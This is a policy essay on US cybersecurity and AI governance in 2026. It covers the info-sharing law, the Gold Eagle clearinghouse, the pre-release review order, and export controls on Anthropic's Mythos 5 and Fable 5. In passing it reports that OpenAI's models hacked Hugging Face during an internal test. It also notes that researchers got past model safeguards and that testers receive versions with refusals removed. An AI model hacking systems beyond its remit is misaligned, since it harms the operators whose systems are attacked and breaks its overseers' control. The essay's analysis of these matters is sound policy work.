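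The claim that companies won't share information without protection is also less certain than its supporters suggest. Congress let the law lapse in autumn 2025 and has since renewed it only for short periods. Michael Daniel, who runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange this information, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal, although the uncertainty may have put off newcomers. This is weak evidence, because the protections were in force for much of that time.

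The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, goes further and calls the law a failure. It says participation in the government's automated system for sharing threat warnings fell by 65 per cent from its 2020 peak, leaving 18 federal and 87 other participants by 2024. One private platform supplied 89 per cent of the public collection. The group adds that American antitrust authorities have said for more than two decades that legitimate sharing of this kind is lawful. These figures are a strong argument against the government's system, but they exclude what companies tell one another directly, which the law also protects. The group wants more decentralised disclosure, and renewing the law seems unlikely to prevent that.

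The law was due to expire again on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap funding bill moved the date to 11 December, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the law for ten years, but the Senate version would not. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked the bill's negotiators to include the ten-year extension, according to Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, who will accept a long renewal only if Congress also stops officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The Trump administration wants the renewal without conditions.

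### Gold Eagle

The White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws, on 14 July under President Trump's June executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The launch came six weeks after the order, about as long as Anthropic took to change Glasswing's terms, so Washington can at least announce a program faster than Tews allowed in her May article.

On the June panel, Schwartz had argued for a clearinghouse. A power company or hospital that used to get two or three patches in an update might now get 50 from each supplier, and it has to test them all. It needs to know which ones are urgent and which have caused trouble elsewhere. The usual severity scores are a poor guide, because they rate each flaw separately. Schwartz had heard that in about 15 per cent of Mythos's finds, flaws that would once have scored low combine into something critical.

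A clearinghouse could also spare maintainers from reading many reports of the same flaw. In August the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury launched a Gold Eagle tool meant to identify duplicates and help check that reports are genuine, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026).

Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that at the launch the administration hadn't said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. According to Tews's August episode, it is run out of the Treasury and built on a Carnegie Mellon coordination centre that dates from 1988. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*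 (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but said the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

The Internet Governance Project opposed the clearinghouse before it launched. It sees it as another central channel that will deliver information too late, and as a way for the state to gain control over AI. It would rather give the models directly to the people who run the networks, as Glasswing did, though it thinks Anthropic's group of chosen partners needs to change. The Project's position is close to Tews's view that industry should lead, but she supports renewing the 2015 law and the Project does not.

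The group is right that network operators know their own systems best. But an operator can't repair a shared open-source library alone, and if more companies get a powerful scanner, the library's maintainers will receive more reports. Trivedi's suggestion to the panel seems more useful. He hoped the clearinghouse would put most of its effort into repairs, including how organisations have used AI to manage them, because he expected plenty of information about flaws.

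### Open-weight models

Anthropic can refuse an applicant access to Mythos or withdraw access later. Nobody can do that with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its weights (the numbers set during training) and run it on their own machines. The August episode raises but does not answer the question of whether Glasswing would still work if an open-weight model became as capable as Mythos.

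Such a model would end the head start that Glasswing gives defenders. It would also make long periods of secrecy harder to justify, since attackers could find the same flaws themselves. But companies would have even more reason to exchange patches and warnings quickly, so there would still be a case for protecting that exchange.

Defenders use open models too. According to Swarztrauber, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a hub for open-source AI, during an internal test, and Hugging Face's security team investigated with a Chinese open model because the safeguards on an American one blocked its requests. A ban on Chinese models would have removed that option.

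Anthropic has since offered a partial alternative. In October 2026 it expanded a programme that gives approved security professionals its most capable models with fewer automatic refusals, and it said that Glasswing's members would move into one of the programme's three tiers. However, a security team would need to apply and qualify before an attack began.

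## Should government review AI models before release?

In a pre-release review, the government tests a model before customers can use it, for instance to see whether it would help someone hack a power company. The review may be voluntary, or companies may need government approval to release a model. Review was officially voluntary in the United States in 2026, but for 18 days in June Anthropic needed a licence to offer two of its models to foreigners.

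### The testing agreements and the order

The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had also renegotiated earlier ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do once someone gets past its refusals. Tews approved of the testing agreements in her May article on industry leadership.

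The White House then drafted an executive order to build on the arrangement. Under the leaked draft, which PPC Land (2026) quotes, developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 90 days. President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning and reportedly passed on industry fears that voluntary review could become a licensing requirement and give China the lead in AI.

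Frazier and Rozenshtein, both law professors, thought the draft was about as mild as a serious response could be. They accepted that companies taking part would release their models later than those that didn't. But they expected the alternative to be worse. Officials would get access through back channels, and after a real attack, a White House under pressure would improvise, which they called "a recipe for overreach."

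Trump signed a revised order on 2 June without a ceremony, according to Fortune (2026). Kevin Frazier, one of the two professors, discussed it with Tews in a joint episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, which Lawfare listed on 16 June (Frazier and Tews, 2026). He told her that the new version cut the testing period to 30 days and included several measures to strengthen cyber defences. Most of those measures, including the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle, were already in the May draft, so the draft's opponents gained little beyond a 60-day cut to the maximum testing period.

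The 30 days also start earlier than Frazier's account suggests. He described a period before a model's general release. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "other trusted partners". The public gets the model after those partners do, and the order doesn't limit how long after. If the partners needed a month to repair their systems, customers could wait two months. But 30 days is a maximum, and a company can offer less time or no access.

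Torres (2026) asks in *Frontier AI and the Cybersecurity Challenges (with Kevin Frazier)*, AEI's description of the episode, whether the process is really voluntary if officials want to review "every model". But the order covers only models whose hacking ability passes a threshold, and Fortune quotes the White House insisting that it was not overseeing all new models.

### Who decides which models count

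The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems, decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". The order gave officials until 1 August to set up classified tests for making that decision and to design the voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether its model is covered. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, advises on the overall design, but the order does not require the NSA director to consult it when deciding which models are covered.

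AEI published an abridged transcript of the podcast under Tews's name as *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?* (2026). She asked the questions and Frazier gave all the answers. When she asked what was still unclear about which models qualify, he wondered why the NSA had been given the job instead of CAISI, and why the process was secret.

There is a reasonable case for the NSA, because its staff know what a useful attack looks like and a published test might tell attackers which skills to look for in a model. But CAISI's agreements already support testing in classified settings, so the need for secrecy alone doesn't explain the choice. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) also warn in *The Next Mythos Moments* that national security agencies lean towards secrecy and central control and have traditionally had little to do with domestic regulation. Companies may not be allowed to see the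 threshold, which would make it hard for them to challenge it if they think it is wrong.

A simpler rule would use training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. A company can work this out in advance, and the European Union and the Biden administration wrote compute thresholds into their rules. Frazier told Tews that compute may once have been a good proxy for risk, but that open-source models are now highly capable and not far behind the most advanced models. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) calls such thresholds arbitrary.

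A compute threshold works only if the dangerous models are also the ones that took the most compute to train. If a model trained with less compute can find the same software flaws, a high threshold will miss it, and a threshold low enough to include it will also cover many harmless models. Testing what models can do avoids this problem, but skilled people have to test every model that might qualify.

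The government may not have enough specialists. Tews noted that the order relies on the cybersecurity agency CISA, and asked what was still unsettled. Frazier replied that CISA had lost staff and that its new director was hiring some back, but not nearly fast enough. The order expands one federal hiring route for cybersecurity specialists, though the expansion depends on money that Congress has already provided. Frazier and Rozenshtein had a similar doubt about CAISI, since companies had recently released six models in three months. Cutting the review from 90 days to 30 pleased the companies but gives the testers less time.

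### Can a voluntary review become compulsory?

Tews put this question to Frazier, who said friends of theirs had already "called foul" on the word "voluntary." A president could publicly praise a company for taking part or single out one that hadn't, and either might affect the company's business.

The order includes a clause stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. Frazier and Rozenshtein read the same clause in the May draft as barring a licensing regime, but it only means that this section doesn't create the power to impose one. Agencies keep any powers they have under other laws, which a later clause expressly preserves.

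The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5, a new model for general use, and Mythos 5, a less restricted version of it. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could access either model, even an Anthropic employee working in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

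Another American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could get past the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and also found in other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The government did not publish its reasons.

The legal basis was also new. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet, without handing over the code, is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests at least some legislators think it lacks that power now. By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the letter.

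The controls also affected a government agency, the NSA, which was using the latest version of Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). On 26 June Commerce restored around 100 organisations' access to Mythos 5 but kept the restrictions on Fable. Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. He cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models might be diverted to the wrong users, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added safeguards before the restrictions were lifted.

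OpenAI got gentler treatment, at least formally. In late June it released its next models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe the administration as "barring" the public release. Both descriptions could be fair, because OpenAI's main rival had just lost two products to a government letter, and a request would have been hard to refuse after that.

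These events don't quite test the June order, because the voluntary framework didn't exist yet and Commerce was acting under export law. They do show that calling a review "voluntary" means little when the same government can close a product overnight. Sacks was right to fear compulsion, but he expected it to grow out of a voluntary review, and it came through export law instead. Frazier and Rozenshtein were right about overreach, but they expected a settled order to make it less likely, and it happened after Trump had signed one.

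Tews and Frazier must have recorded their conversation between 2 and 16 June. The transcript AEI published on 9 July doesn't mention the Fable controls, so it doesn't show what either speaker thought of them.

### Retraining workers

Tews also asked what AI means for workforce development and education. Frazier began his answer by saying he loved "that idea of an infinity loop". The phrase was apparently hers, and seems to mean that people should keep returning to education throughout their careers.

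In the rest of the published discussion, Frazier said that people who think they have finished learning at 18 or 22 will probably be wrong. But he said employers have little reason to train young staff. He had seen a figure of 1.1 years for the average time a member of Generation Z stays in a job early in their career, so an employer who spends six months on training might get only a few months of work in return. He suggested a larger tax benefit for companies that train people, or agreements under which employees who leave for better pay help cover the cost.

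The second idea fits the problem better, because a tax benefit makes training cheaper but doesn't make anyone stay. The second idea could trap a young worker in a bad job, though. Frazier also worried about what he calls a "tokenocracy", in which some firms and people can afford much more and better AI than others. His example was Kirkland & Ellis, a large law firm building its own AI tool, which smaller firms can't afford to do.

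### Industry leadership or a binding law

The Fable controls support part of Tews's argument that AI companies should lead on cybersecurity and Washington should follow. A company reportedly found the weakness, and the government's response took a defensive tool away from its users. The chief executive of ThreatLocker, a security firm, told Nextgov that the controls restricted only organisations that "desperately need to test their systems".

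But her approach relies on companies telling the government what they find. Leicht and Phillips-Robins, fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, think the ad hoc response to Mythos makes that less likely. An executive whose next model turned out to be good at designing pathogens might hesitate to report it if doing so would probably lead to a ban.

They also think Mythos was an easy case. Defenders could use the model to find and patch flaws, and a few weeks' head start may have been enough. Preparing for a biological threat takes far longer because it requires vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment. Open-weight models are also harder, because attackers can remove their safeguards. They propose starting with voluntary reviews at CAISI and building up its staff, with legislation later because they doubted Congress would pass a major AI bill in 2026. Their plan is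 compatible with much of what Tews proposes. The main difference is how much the government needs to prepare before the next surprise. If the government is a partner that only follows, it will probably act too late against a biological threat.

Beier and MacCarthy, writing for the Brookings Institution, want Congress to go much further. Every frontier model would need a federal licence, which would require the company to pass an audit by an approved outside firm. NIST or a similar body would set the standards, with advice from industry and civil society. The rules would at first cover only serious risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, meaning AI systems that take harmful actions without effective human oversight. Companies that broke the rules could face civil or criminal penalties. The law would also tie export controls to the same standards, so that officials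 couldn't bypass the licensing system by sending another letter.

Requiring a licence before release is the opposite of the light-touch approach, and the obvious objection is delay. To address this, Beier and MacCarthy borrow a rule from American merger law that makes approval automatic a fixed time after a company submits its audit. This protects companies from a slow agency, but it also means that an understaffed agency would approve models nobody had examined, so the plan needs the same experts that the voluntary system lacks. The plan's best feature may be its limit on export controls, which would have helped Anthropic in June more than the voluntary framework could.

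AEI's writers disagree about how much government should do. In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, Bailey (2026) calls the June episode "vibe policymaking" and complains that the weakness behind it was also in less capable models that had been public since October 2025. He wants regular government access before release, a national standard for outside audits, and a response fixed in advance for each level of risk. In *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, Howell (2026) argues that AI leaders should look for solutions themselves and not pass the problem to politicians. In December, Howell (2026) added in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that the industries using AI also have risks to manage, and that model developers can't be expected to do it alone. Tews seems to stand somewhere between Bailey and Howell.

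In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) also challenge her preference for existing law. They apply the idea of technical debt, which Tews uses to explain why old software is dangerous, to legislation. In their view, officials add another hasty patch each time they stretch a law written for another industry to cover a new technology. They want Congress to set up an expert agency instead. The Fable letter illustrates their complaint well, because Commerce had to treat logging in to a chatbot as an export. Their argument is weaker where the old law fits well, as it does for fraud, which is a crime whether or not the fraudster used AI.

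If Congress does legislate, it will have to decide whether federal law should override state laws on the same subject, which is known as preemption. New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, and a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily suspend some state AI laws, according to Pillsbury (2026). Illinois has since become the first state to require outside audits of AI models. Bailey blames confused federal policy for this patchwork of state laws. Beier and MacCarthy would have federal law override state laws only on biological and cyber risks, and for now would leave consumer protection, local privacy rules and lawsuits over harm to the states.

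The administration has meanwhile moved towards audits without a law. On 29 September AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors should check.
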